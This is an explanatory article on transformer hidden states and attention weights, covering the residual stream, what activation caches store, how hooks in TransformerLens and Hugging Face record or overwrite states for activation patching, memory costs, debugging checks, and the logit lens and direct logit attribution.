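# Hidden states and attention weights in transformers: what is stored and how it is used for causal intervention

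## The states a transformer produces, and what it means to intervene on them

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or word fragment. Along the way it computes many intermediate vectors and tables. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can copy these and compare copies from two texts. They can also perform a causal intervention, which means overwriting one of them during a run to see whether the prediction changes. Researchers use causal interventions to find out which intermediate quantities the prediction depends on. Much of the work concerns hidden states, which are vectors that each belong to one token at one depth of the network, and attention weights, which determine how much one token's vector takes from another's.

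### From text to logits

Before the model runs, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model has a learned vector, called an embedding, for each vocabulary entry, and starts by looking up the embedding of each token. The width of these vectors, d, stays the same throughout the network. It is a few hundred numbers in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.

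A stack of blocks then updates the vectors. Each block contains an attention layer, which carries information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to width d. The numbers in the longer list are the MLP's neurons.

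After the last block, the model multiplies the vector at each position by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary entry. This produces the logits, one raw score for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by their sum. The logits at each position score the token that comes after it, so when the model continues a text, it chooses the new token using only the final vector at the last position. This describes the decoder-only design of the GPT models, in which a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a full account of it.

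### One block, and the sum that builds up

Write h(0) for the embedding and h(l) for the hidden state after block l. A block makes two additions:

m(l) = h(l−1) + Attn(Norm(h(l−1)))

h(l) = m(l) + MLP(Norm(m(l)))

Norm is a rescaling step that keeps training stable. The LayerNorm version subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. A common alternative, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Early transformers normalised the output of each layer. Modern ones normalise the input, hence the name "pre-norm", and this has a useful consequence: nothing ever rescales h itself. Layers only add to it. With a(l) for the attention output of block l and f(l) for its MLP output, substituting each block into the next gives

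h(l) = h(0) + a(1) + f(1) + a(2) + f(2) + … + a(l) + f(l)

The attention output is in turn a sum over heads. The smallest standard GPT-2 has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, so its last hidden state is a sum of 157 vectors: the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs (counting position information as part of the embedding and leaving out bias terms).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and builds its description of the whole model around it. It treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its output through another. What a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds a vector that cancels it, so block 20 can use something from block 3. Because layers read from and write to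 the stream only through matrices, rotating the whole space and the matrices to match would give the same model, so a single coordinate of h(l) need not mean anything on its own.

The stream also carries the output of far more neurons than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate a ratio of about 100 to 1 halfway up a 50-layer model. Their experiments covered only toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they set normalisation aside. But it follows algebraically from the two block equations that the stream is the sum of the embedding and the earlier layers' outputs, so this holds for every model that follows those equations.

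Later terms in the sum depend on earlier ones. For example, a(9) is a function of h(8), which already contains everything that blocks 1 to 8 added. Subtracting the output of a head in block 3 from the final hidden state therefore removes only the head's direct contribution and leaves whatever later layers computed from it. Measuring the head's full effect requires removing its output at block 3 and rerunning the rest of the network.

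Ferrando and colleagues also write the logits as a sum, by multiplying each term of the final hidden state by the unembedding matrix. Most models apply one more Norm before that multiplication, and its divisor depends on the whole vector, so the split into separate contributions is exact only while the divisor stays at the value it had in the run being analyzed.

### Inside one attention head

The heads of an attention layer run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. For a text of n tokens, stack the normalised hidden states into a matrix X with n rows and d columns. One head computes:

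Q = X W_Q, K = X W_K, V = X W_V

S = QKᵀ / √d_head

A = softmax(S), applied to each row

output = AV

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, one of each per token. Their length, d_head, is often 64 or 128. The entry of S in row i and column j is the attention score, which is the dot product of token i's query with token j's key, scaled down so that it does not grow with d_head. Softmax turns each row of S into a row of attention weights in A, and row i of AV is the average of the value vectors, weighted by row i of A. Multiplying AV by W_O returns it to width d so that it can be added to the residual stream.

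Before the softmax, a causal mask sets every score with j later than i to minus infinity, and the corresponding weights come out as exactly zero. Here is a head's weight table for three tokens, from invented scores (0 and 1 in the second row; 2, 1 and 0 in the third):

| | The | nurse | said |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| nurse | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 |
| said | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

A head's attention weights form a triangular table in which each row sums to one but columns have no fixed total. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is the same for every head and every text. Within a row, a higher score for one token lowers the weights on the others, and the weights sum to one even when no earlier token is useful to the head.

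Elhage and colleagues stress that a head does two separable things. W_Q and W_K determine which positions information comes from, while W_V and W_O determine what information moves. A large attention weight does not guarantee that much information moves, because the value vector it multiplies may be close to zero. Ferrando and colleagues warn that looking only at the weights ignores the size of these vectors.

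### What there is to store

The names on the right below come from *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, in the documentation for TransformerLens, a Python library that saves these tensors during a run. H is the number of heads in a layer, and d_mlp is the number of MLP neurons. In practice, the arrays often have an extra first dimension for processing several texts at once.

| Tensor, for one block | Shape | Name |
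|---|---|---|
| Hidden state entering the block, h(l−1) | n × d | resid_pre |
| State between attention and MLP, m(l) | n × d | resid_mid |
| Hidden state leaving the block, h(l) | n × d | resid_post |
| Queries, keys, values | n × H × d_head each | q, k, v |
| Attention scores | H × n × n | attn_scores |
| Attention weights | H × n × n | pattern |
| Averaged values, AV | n × H × d_head | z |
| Head outputs after W_O | n × H × d | result |
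| MLP neurons before and after the nonlinearity | n × d_mlp | pre, post |
| Divisor used by Norm | n × 1 | scale |

The library's example runs a tiny model with eight blocks and d = 64 on the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the". The prompt takes seven positions because the library puts a start marker before the six words. The hidden states h(0) to h(8) contain 9 × 7 × 64 numbers, or about 4,000. With a vocabulary of 50,257, there are about 352,000 logits.

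### Three things called a cache

An activation cache is the set of internal tensors that a researcher saves from one forward pass (one run of the model over a text). It can hold everything in the table above or just a few rows. People sometimes use "cached attention" to mean the saved attention weights, which are one entry in the cache.

The key-value cache is part of ordinary text generation, not a research tool. Because of the causal mask, a token's keys and values don't change when more text is added after it. Text-generation software therefore stores them, and for each new token computes only that token's query, key and value and one new row of attention weights per head. It discards the row once the head has used it, so the cache contains no attention weights, and getting them requires running the text again.

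A key-value cache grows with every token, and recent models try to shrink it. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes attention layers that merge the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into a single entry. At a context of one million tokens, the larger model needs 10% of the cache of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. A column of the attention table may therefore represent a group of tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reviews linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a state of fixed size. A linear-attention layer has no table of softmax weights to save.

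### Overwriting a state

A stored state shows what the model computed, but not whether the output depended on it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates this with block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though nothing in the pond uses the word.

An experimenter intervenes by running the model on a text, replacing one state with a different value at a chosen point, and letting the model compute the rest from the replacement. In code, a hook (a small function attached to that point) replaces the state. The learned matrices don't change. Suppose the replaced state is h(5) at the fourth token. Everything up to block 5 is unaffected, and so are the first three tokens at every depth, because the mask stops them from attending to the fourth. From block 6 on, the fourth token's states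 change, and so do the states of later tokens wherever their heads give the fourth some weight. If the prediction changes, it depended on the replaced state, at least for this text and this replacement value.

The replacement can be uninformative, such as a vector of zeros, in which case the intervention is an ablation, or it can come from the same model running on another text. Millière and Buckner use the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". The experimenter saves a state from the run on the France prompt (the donor run) and inserts it into the run on the Germany prompt (the receiving run). If the receiving run now outputs "Paris", the saved state carried something that selects the answer. Replacing a state with one from another run is usually called activation patching, and sometimes interchange intervention.

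Some outcomes follow from the architecture alone. The tokens before the country name have identical states in both runs, so swapping those states does nothing. Replacing the embedding of "Germany" with that of "France" amounts to changing the prompt. Replacing the final layer's hidden state at the last position reproduces the donor run's answer, since the logits are a function of that vector. Swaps at the layers and positions in between can show where the answer stops depending on the state at the country name and starts depending on the state at the last position.

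Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to GPT-2 in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. In their worked example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", but gives "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4% after "The man said that". They kept the nurse prompt and set single coordinates of the hidden state to the values they take under the man prompt. The resulting change in the model's output is the indirect effect, the part of the prompt's effect that passes through those coordinates. Changing the prompt while holding the coordinates at their original values gives the direct effect, which doesn't pass through them. They intervened on attention weights in the same way, using other sentences.

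In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network follows a particular algorithm by replacing a state in one run with the state at the same location in another. For example, if one location in a network that adds three numbers holds the sum of the first two, then running (1, 2, 3) with that location's state from (4, 5, 6) should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. They applied the same test to BERT, an older transformer without a causal mask, which they had trained to judge how one sentence bears on another. Classifiers could identify the relation between two noun phrases from the states at nearly every location tested, but swapping those states had the effect the algorithm predicted at only a few. Giulianelli and colleagues had already altered the internal states of a recurrent language model in 2018, in work that the paper cites.

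Terms vary between papers. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) calls the receiving input the "base" and the donor input the "source". *Causal Abstraction* (2023) widens the definition of a swap to include cases where the donor run itself contains an intervention, and cases where the experimenter changes coordinates and then replaces only some of the new coordinates.

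### Models without a single running sum

Several recent models depart from the two block equations, and what counts as "the hidden state" changes with them. DeepSeek-V4 follows a design from *mHC* (2025) that keeps several parallel residual streams per token. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a modified version with four. In DeepSeek-V4's update (with the symbols renamed),

X(l+1) = M X(l) + w F(r X(l))

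X has one row per stream, and F is an attention or MLP layer. The coefficients r combine the streams into one input vector, w distributes the output across the streams, and M mixes the streams with one another. The model computes r, w and M separately for each token. The entries of M are nonnegative, and each row and column sums to one. Because the columns sum to one, mixing doesn't change the sum of the streams. That sum is therefore still a running total of layer outputs, now with weights that vary by token, although the individual streams are no longer running totals.

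Attention residuals are a bigger change. A plain residual stream adds every layer's output with weight one, so the total grows with depth and each layer's share shrinks. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives a formula for the alternative, in which the input to layer l is a weighted sum of the embedding and all earlier layer outputs. Each layer computes its softmax weights, which sum to one, from a learned query. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a less resource-intensive variant that sums outputs within groups of eight layers and applies the weights to the group totals. In a plain pre-norm model, later blocks can read the results of a position's first l blocks at that position only through h(l), so overwriting h(l) replaces everything they can read there. Information that later tokens already read from the position in blocks 1 to l remains in their own states. With full attention residuals,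 overwriting the input to layer l directly affects only that layer, because later layers still read the earlier outputs, which the overwrite leaves unchanged.

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, note that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with several. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams, set two streams to zero, restored one from its stored values, and measured how much of the damage to the predictions this undid. They also froze the mixing coefficients at their values from an undisturbed run, so not everything downstream was recomputed. With streams 1 and 3 at zero, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage on average and restoring stream 1 undid 67%, though the contents of the streams had looked fairly similar. These results come from a single, rather weak model, which passed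 their check for knowing the answer on 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. They therefore measured shifts in the whole distribution over next tokens.

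## Recording hidden states and attention weights during a forward pass

### How a hook reads or replaces a tensor

Most researchers run open models in PyTorch, a Python library that builds a network from nested objects called modules. A transformer block is a module, and so is the attention layer inside it. Each module has a forward method that takes and returns tensors. A user can register a function called a hook on any module, and PyTorch calls it with the module's output every time the forward method finishes. If the hook returns a tensor, the rest of the network uses that tensor instead of the original output, and if it returns nothing, the output stays the same. Researchers can therefore use a hook to record the output by copying it into a dictionary, or to intervene by returning a tensor they recorded earlier.

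Ordinary hooks reach only tensors that enter or leave a module. Attention scores are usually a temporary variable inside the attention layer's forward method, and no module returns them. To make them accessible to hooks, TransformerLens adds modules called HookPoints (*The Hook System*). Each HookPoint has a fixed name, returns its input unchanged, and exists only so that a hook can attach to it.

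With these in place, the swap between the France and Germany prompts takes two calls:

```python
_, cache = model.run_with_cache("The capital of France is")
saved = cache["blocks.5.hook_out"]

def write_country(state, hook):
    state[:, 4] = saved[:, 4]
    return state

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    "The capital of Germany is",
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.hook_out", write_country)],
)
```

`run_with_cache` attaches a recording hook to every HookPoint, runs the model, removes the hooks, and returns the logits and the activation cache. `run_with_hooks` takes pairs of a name and a function, attaches each function at the named point, and removes it after the run. When the Germany run reaches the named point, `write_country` receives the hidden states there, overwrites the one at position 4, and returns the result. It also receives the HookPoint, so one function can use the point's name to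 behave differently at different points.

The country name is at position 4 because the start marker takes position 0. Without a marker, the country name would be at position 3 and the same code would overwrite the state at "is".

Saving everything is wasteful if the analysis needs only one tensor per block. `run_with_cache` accepts a filter on hook names and a slice of positions, and it can move the recordings to another device, such as from the GPU to CPU memory. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module*, moving them during the run slows it down considerably. Hooks can also run on the backward pass, where they receive gradients instead of states. Automatic removal must then be switched off so that the hooks stay attached until the gradients have been computed.

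nnsight and pyvene are two other libraries for the same job. An nnsight user writes the reads and replacements as ordinary Python statements inside a tracing block. A pyvene user lists the layers, components and positions in a configuration, then passes in a receiving text and one or more donor texts.

### Named points, and two sets of names

Code written for TransformerLens before 2026 loads models through a class called HookedTransformer, which reimplements each architecture inside the library. The maintainers changed this because every new architecture needed a lot of work and any divergence from the original code could introduce bugs (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). The replacement, TransformerBridge, keeps the original implementation from Hugging Face's transformers library, which most open models use, and places hook points around its parts. It covered 48 architectures at its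 release in April 2026. The maintainers plan to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version.

The table covers one block, in order from input to output. The index i starts at zero, so block l in the two block equations has i = l − 1.

| Tensor | HookedTransformer | TransformerBridge |
|---|---|---|
| h(l−1), entering the block | blocks.i.hook_resid_pre | blocks.i.hook_in |
| Queries | blocks.i.attn.hook_q | blocks.i.attn.q.hook_out |
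| Attention scores | blocks.i.attn.hook_attn_scores | blocks.i.attn.hook_attn_scores |
| Attention weights | blocks.i.attn.hook_pattern | blocks.i.attn.hook_pattern |
| Attention output, a(l) | blocks.i.hook_attn_out | blocks.i.attn.hook_out |
| m(l), before the MLP | blocks.i.hook_resid_mid | blocks.i.ln2.hook_in |
| MLP output, f(l) | blocks.i.hook_mlp_out | blocks.i.mlp.hook_out |
| h(l), leaving the block | blocks.i.hook_resid_post | blocks.i.hook_out |

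The bridge keeps many of the old names as aliases, but they need checking. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives `attn.hook_out` as the new name for both `hook_attn_out` and `hook_resid_mid`, which are different tensors. In a pre-norm model, `ln2.hook_in` minus `hook_in` must equal a(l), so comparing the returned tensor with this difference shows which one it is. The same page lists `hook_scale` as an alias for the full output of the normalisation step, which has d numbers per position. In HookedTransformer, `hook_scale` held the divisor, which is one number per position. Code that multiplies or divides by it may still run but give wrong values.

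A larger difference is that HookedTransformer changes the model's weights by default when it loads them, while the bridge leaves them alone. HookedTransformer folds the learned scale of each normalization layer into the matrix that follows, and it subtracts the mean from every vector that a layer writes to the residual stream. It also centres the unembedding matrix, which shifts all logits at a position by the same amount. These changes don't affect the probabilities in a LayerNorm model, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway and a common shift in the logits doesn't affect the softmax. But they do change the hidden states, so a state saved under HookedTransformer isn't a valid replacement for one in a bridge run of the same model, even though the shapes match.

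According to the TransformerLens migration guide, `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old weight processing. According to the hook-system page, it also restores the old hook names. Someone who calls it only for the names therefore changes the weights too, unless they pass `no_processing=True`.

Which point to record depends on the question. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how models still give the right answer after part of the input has been corrupted. They trained attention-only transformers with 4 and 10 layers on number sequences. At each layer, they saved the attention output before the skip connection (which carries the old state past the layer) is added, and the state after the addition. When they replaced states from the corrupted run with clean ones, most of the effect at corrupted positions in the first layer came through the skip connection,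 so recording only attention outputs would have missed it.

Garg and Beck recorded only the output of each block in five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. That output combines the incoming state, the attention output and the MLP output, so these recordings cannot be used to separate the attention and MLP contributions.

### What Hugging Face transformers returns

The transformers library can return hidden states and attention weights without the user writing hooks. Setting `output_hidden_states=True` and `output_attentions=True` adds two tuples to the output. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, `hidden_states` has one tensor for the embeddings plus one per layer, and `attentions` has one tensor per layer, which contains the weights after the softmax. A model with 32 layers therefore returns 33 hidden-state tensors and 32 attention tensors.

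The extra entry in `hidden_states` causes off-by-one errors. `hidden_states[10]` is h(10), the output of the tenth block, which TransformerLens calls `blocks.9.hook_out`. If a researcher matches the numbers and writes `hidden_states[10]` at `blocks.10.hook_out`, the state goes in one block too late. This erases everything the eleventh block would have added at that position, and no error message appears because the shapes agree. Attention weights use the same numbering as TransformerLens's blocks, so layer i computes `attentions[i]` from `hidden_states[i]` and outputs `hidden_states[i+1]`.

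The last entry of `hidden_states` is h(L), the output of the last block (L is the number of blocks), in some models, and h(L) after the final Norm in others. Hugging Face warns that `hidden_states[-1]` does not always match `last_hidden_state`, because some models normalise or otherwise process the final state when they return it. If a model returns the unembedding product as its logits without further changes, multiplying `hidden_states[-1]` by the unembedding matrix shows which state is stored. If the result equals the logits, the entry is already normalised. If it matches only when the final Norm is applied to the entry before multiplying, the entry is the raw state.

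Mistaking the normalised final state for the last block's raw output damages several analyses. RMSNorm computes g ⊙ x / rms(x), where g is the learned scale and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Applying it a second time gives g ⊙ g ⊙ x / rms(g ⊙ x), which multiplies every coordinate by its learned scale twice. A graph of the hidden state's length at each layer will show a sudden jump at the end that isn't in the residual stream. Writing a normalised state into the last block's output sends it through Norm again before the logits. A hook on the last block avoids the ambiguity because it records the state before the final Norm runs.

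The transformers library now also uses hooks internally. Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* shows one hook that takes the first output of each block as the hidden state and another that takes the second output of each attention layer as the attention weights. The second hook runs after the layer has used the weights to average the values, so overwriting the weights at that point would change the weights the model returns but not its prediction. An intervention on the weights has to happen between the softmax and the averaging, which is where TransformerLens puts `hook_pattern`.

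These capture hooks also attach only to modules of particular classes. If a user builds a model directly and swaps in a custom layer class without adding it to the library's list, the hooks never fire on the new layers. The user can detect this by counting the entries in each tuple.

Until February 2026, transformers recorded intermediate outputs by replacing the forward methods of the relevant modules on every call and restoring them afterwards. Cyrilvallez (2026), a contributor to the library, explains in *Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation* that two threads running one model at the same time could mix up their recordings, and that memory use grew without limit. The new version uses hooks, which it installs the first time someone asks for intermediate outputs. On Llama 3.1 8B, with two sequences of 56 tokens, a run took 34.1 milliseconds when it returned attention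 weights and 33.3 when it did not. Both runs used the slower "eager" attention, so the comparison leaves out the main slowdown from saving attention weights, which is having to use eager attention.

### Why fast attention leaves no weights to save

Eager attention computes a head's equations step by step, building the full tables S and A before it averages the values. A fused kernel, such as FlashAttention, combines these steps into one GPU program and processes the keys in small blocks held in fast on-chip memory. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* describes the full attention matrix as the bottleneck that such methods avoid.

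The difficulty in working block by block is that softmax divides by a sum over all keys, and the kernel has only some of them at a time. It solves this with running totals. For one query, it keeps the largest score so far, M, the sum of exponentials so far, s, and the weighted sum of value vectors so far, o. When a new block arrives with scores x_j and values v_j, it computes

M′ = max(M, largest x_j)

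s′ = s · exp(M − M′) + Σ exp(x_j − M′)

o′ = o · exp(M − M′) + Σ exp(x_j − M′) v_j

After the last block, o / s is the head's output for that query. The factor exp(M − M′) rescales the old totals whenever a larger score appears, which keeps the exponentials from overflowing. The weight on key j would be exp(x_j − M) / s, but s reaches its final value only at the end, and by then the kernel has discarded most of the scores. The kernel never holds a complete row of weights, so a hook cannot copy or overwrite one.

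By default, the transformers library calls PyTorch's attention function, "sdpa", which picks the fastest available kernel on a GPU. The test scripts that Cyrilvallez published with the change load the model with `attn_implementation="eager"` whenever they collect attention weights. A researcher can also switch implementations during a session with `set_attn_implementation`, using eager attention for a few recordings and a fast kernel for everything else.

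The other route is a custom attention function, which the transformers library lets a user register under a new name. The function must return the attention output and may also return the weights. It can save only the rows or heads of interest, or replace weights before they are used to average the value vectors. Unless the user also registers a mask function under the same name, the library passes no mask, and an attention function that relies on the library for its causal mask will let every token attend to later ones.

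If you only need to read the attention weights, you can get them more efficiently by saving the queries and keys while running the model with a fast kernel, then computing the rows you want afterwards. Many models rotate the queries and keys to encode position, and the saved copies must be taken after this rotation. The output of the query projection, `attn.q.hook_out`, comes before the rotation.

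### The memory cost

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, a width of 4,096, and 32 query heads of width 128. It has 8 key heads and 8 value heads, each shared by four query heads. The table shows the storage needed to save one text of 8,192 tokens at 16 bits (two bytes) per number, where n is the length of the text.

| Tensor | Numbers per layer | One layer | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state after the block | 4,096 n | 67 MB | 2.1 GB |
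| Attention weights | 32 n² | 4.3 GB | 137 GB |
| Keys and values | 2 × 8 × 128 n | 34 MB | 1.1 GB |
| Each head's output after W_O | 32 × 4,096 n | 2.1 GB | 69 GB |

The attention weights alone would not fit on an 80 GB GPU. Eager attention needs less memory if the weights are not saved, because the program can free one layer's table before it computes the next. A hook can keep memory use low by saving only the part of each table that the analysis needs. For the last token, the rows of all 32 heads take about 0.5 MB per layer, or 17 MB for the whole model.

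Only the attention weights grow with the square of the length. With H counting the query heads, they take as much space as the hidden states when

n × d = H × n², which gives n = d / H

For this model, the attention weights and hidden states are the same size at 4,096 / 32 = 128 tokens, where each takes about 1 MB per layer. For a longer prompt of n tokens, the weights are n / 128 times as large as the hidden states, which is 64 times at 8,192 tokens. The weights are larger than the keys and values from 64 tokens on. Many experiments in this field use prompts of a few dozen tokens, where saving all the attention weights takes little space.

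Per-head outputs take a lot of memory once each head's part is multiplied by its own slice of W_O, which expands it to the full width of a hidden state. Before that step, the outputs of all 32 heads together have 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers per position, the same as one hidden state. TransformerLens can save these smaller outputs and do the multiplication after the run. Saving the queries and keys, which are enough to reconstruct any row of attention weights, takes 84 MB per layer, about a fiftieth of the memory needed for the full table of weights.

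### Padding and generated text

To process several texts at once, software pads the shorter ones to a common length and masks out the padding in the attention layers. The padded positions still have hidden states, which are cached with the rest, so an average over positions has to exclude them. If the padding is on the right, index −1 selects a padding token in every text but the longest. If it is on the left, index −1 selects the last real token, but positions counted from the start shift by a different amount in each text.

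Left padding also makes the softmax undefined for padding tokens. The causal mask lets the first padding token attend only to itself, and the padding mask blocks that too, so all its scores are minus infinity and the softmax divides zero by zero. TransformerLens replaces these undefined values before `hook_pattern`, but a custom attention function has to handle them itself.

A padding mask usually marks real tokens with 1 and padding with 0. The model adds a floating-point mask for the full attention table to the attention scores, so 0 keeps a connection and minus infinity removes it. Hugging Face warns against reusing ones and zeros in a floating-point mask. A 0 would remove nothing and a 1 would only raise a score slightly, so the model would effectively run without a mask.

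When a model generates text with a key-value cache, the first forward pass covers the whole prompt, and each later pass covers only the newest token. For a prompt of n tokens, a hook therefore receives a tensor with n positions on the first pass and one position on each later pass. The `write_country` function above would fail on the second pass because the tensor has no position 4. In the transformers library, the cache is called `past_key_values`. The documentation describes its contents as "pre-computed hidden-states", but it contains keys and values, not the residual stream.

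### Checking that the recording and the intervention work

Before trusting any result, a researcher can test the setup by saving h(l) from a run on some text, running the same text again with a hook that returns the saved tensor, and comparing the logits. The logits should match because the hook replaces the state with an identical copy. If they don't, the likely causes are a wrong layer index when saving or restoring the state, a shift in position, or a conversion between number formats.

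The match need not be exact to the last digit. GPU programs add numbers in an order that depends on the kernel and the batch shape, and in finite precision the order affects the result. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format that Cyrilvallez's scripts use, rounding can change a number by up to about 0.4%. Comparing two runs without any intervention shows how much variation to expect. Eager and fused attention implement the same formula but can give slightly different results, so the donor and receiving runs should use the same implementation.

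Mixture-of-experts models need a larger numerical tolerance. A router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, and a tiny numerical difference can make it choose another MLP with a quite different output. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* compares the TransformerLens version of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, with the original in half precision, and reports absolute errors in the logits with a standard deviation of about 0.002. That figure comes from two different implementations, so two runs of the same code on the same hardware should usually agree more closely.

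The write-back test also passes if the hook never runs, since the logits don't change, or if the code uses the same wrong name for saving and writing. Replacing the state with zeros should clearly change the logits. If it doesn't, the hook isn't connected to the computation.

Leftover hooks are a common cause of failure. A PyTorch hook stays on the model until someone removes it, so if a researcher registers a faulty hook, corrects the function and registers it again, both versions run. `run_with_hooks` avoids this by removing its hooks after the run, but hooks that a user adds by hand stay until a call to `reset_hooks`, and hooks marked as permanent stay even then unless the call specifically includes them. In a notebook, a hook left over from one experiment can alter the "clean" run of the next. A researcher can detect this by comparing the clean logits with those of a freshly loaded model.

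Another check confirms the location of the change by subtracting the hidden states of an ordinary run from those of a run in which a hook changes h(l) at one position p. The difference must be zero, up to rounding, at every position in h(0) to h(l−1). In h(l) it must be nonzero only at p, and in every later layer it must remain zero at positions before p. In TransformerLens, calling `run_with_cache` inside a `with model.hooks(...)` block records the changed run. Hooks at the same point run in the order they were registered, so a recording hook registered before the intervention saves the old value and makes h(l) look unchanged.

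If the differences begin one layer too early or too late, an index is off by one. If they appear at positions before p, later tokens are affecting earlier ones, which in a decoder-only model means the causal mask is missing. This happens when a custom attention function has no matching mask function.

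## What stored states show when nothing is changed

An activation cache from an unmodified run provides only observational evidence. It is still a good starting point, because one forward pass produces the states at every layer and position, and reading them can help identify which ones are worth overwriting.

### The logit lens

The logit lens treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the last one. It applies the model's final Norm and its unembedding matrix W_U to h(l):

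lens(l) = Norm(h(l)) W_U

This gives a full set of logits for every layer and position. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive it from the model's real output. In a model with L blocks, that is

logits = Norm(h(l) + a(l+1) + f(l+1) + … + a(L) + f(L)) W_U

The lens sets every term after h(l) to zero. It therefore shows what the model would predict if the remaining blocks added nothing.

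The TransformerLens documentation applies the lens to the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the" and gives the rank of " road" at the last position, using the tiny model with eight blocks described earlier:

| State | h(0) | h(1) | h(2) | h(3) | h(4) | h(5) | h(6) | h(7) | h(8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of " road" | 4,442 | 382 | 982 | 1,160 | 408 | 145 | 78 | 387 | 6 |

Ranks count from zero, so at the end six tokens still score higher than " road". At h(0) the last position contains only the embedding of " the" and its position, so any text of the same length ending in " the" would give the same first rank, 4,442.

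The rank of " road" gets worse after blocks 2, 3 and 7, but those blocks didn't necessarily do harm. Block 7 may have added something that block 8 uses to raise " road", and the lens reading at h(7) leaves block 8 out. A rank also depends on the other 50,256 logits, so " road" can fall in the ranking while its own logit rises.

The lens assumes that intermediate states represent information in the same way as the final state, which training doesn't require. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. They also averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the average of the model's real output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and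 Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

Their alternative, the tuned lens, first applies a learned matrix A(l) and offset b(l) to the hidden state:

tuned(l) = Norm(h(l) A(l) + b(l)) W_U

They trained A(l) and b(l) for each layer so that the result matched the model's final output as closely as possible. The tuned lens was much less biased than the plain lens and predicted the next token better. To find out whether it relied on the same information as the model, though, they had to intervene by removing the directions that mattered most to the tuned lens from the hidden states. This tended to change the model's output disproportionately too.

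*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls the logit lens correlational rather than causal. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how language models choose a script, applies the lens only to the last ten layers, where the readings are legible. It treats these readings as a sign of what can be decoded.

A lens reading can also lag behind the computation. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) compared the lens with activation patching on multiple-choice questions in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. In Olmo 7B Instruct, swapping the state after layer 24 at the last position changed which letter the model chose. The largest increases in that letter's lens logit came later, at layers 26 and 29. When the choices had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, the lens readings in some models first favoured A, B, C and D and switched to the labels in the question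 only in a late layer.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution calculates how much each part of the final hidden state (the embedding and each layer's output) adds to one token's logit. Call these parts c₁, c₂ and so on. Let u be the token's column of W_U, multiplied by the learned scale of the final Norm, and let s be the divisor that Norm used in the run. Leaving out constants,

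logit = (c₁ · u) / s + (c₂ · u) / s + …

With LayerNorm, each part must first have its own mean subtracted.

The split is exact only if each part is divided by the divisor stored from the run. Suppose the final state is (8, 8), the sum of (1, 1) from one layer and (7, 7) from another, and the token's direction u is (1, 0). The root mean square of (8, 8) is 8, so RMSNorm divides by 8 and the logit is 1. With the same divisor, the layers contribute 0.125 and 0.875. If each part were normalized separately, (1, 1) would be divided by 1 and (7, 7) by 7. Both layers would then seem to contribute 1, and the total would be twice the real logit.

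The logit lens instead treats h(l) as a complete final state, so it normally recomputes the divisor from h(l). The choice of divisor doesn't change the ranks in the chicken table, because dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps their order. If the lens also uses the stored s, its logit at h(l) is the sum of the direct contributions up to block l. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies the lens before the attention layer and before the MLP in each block, which helps separate their effects when a model counting characters suppresses the right answer.

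Attributing the difference between two logits is often more useful than attributing a single logit. A layer that raises every logit equally gets a positive score for each token but leaves the probabilities unchanged. For "John and Mary went to the shops, John gave a bag to", TransformerLens recommends using the direction for " Mary" minus the direction for " John".

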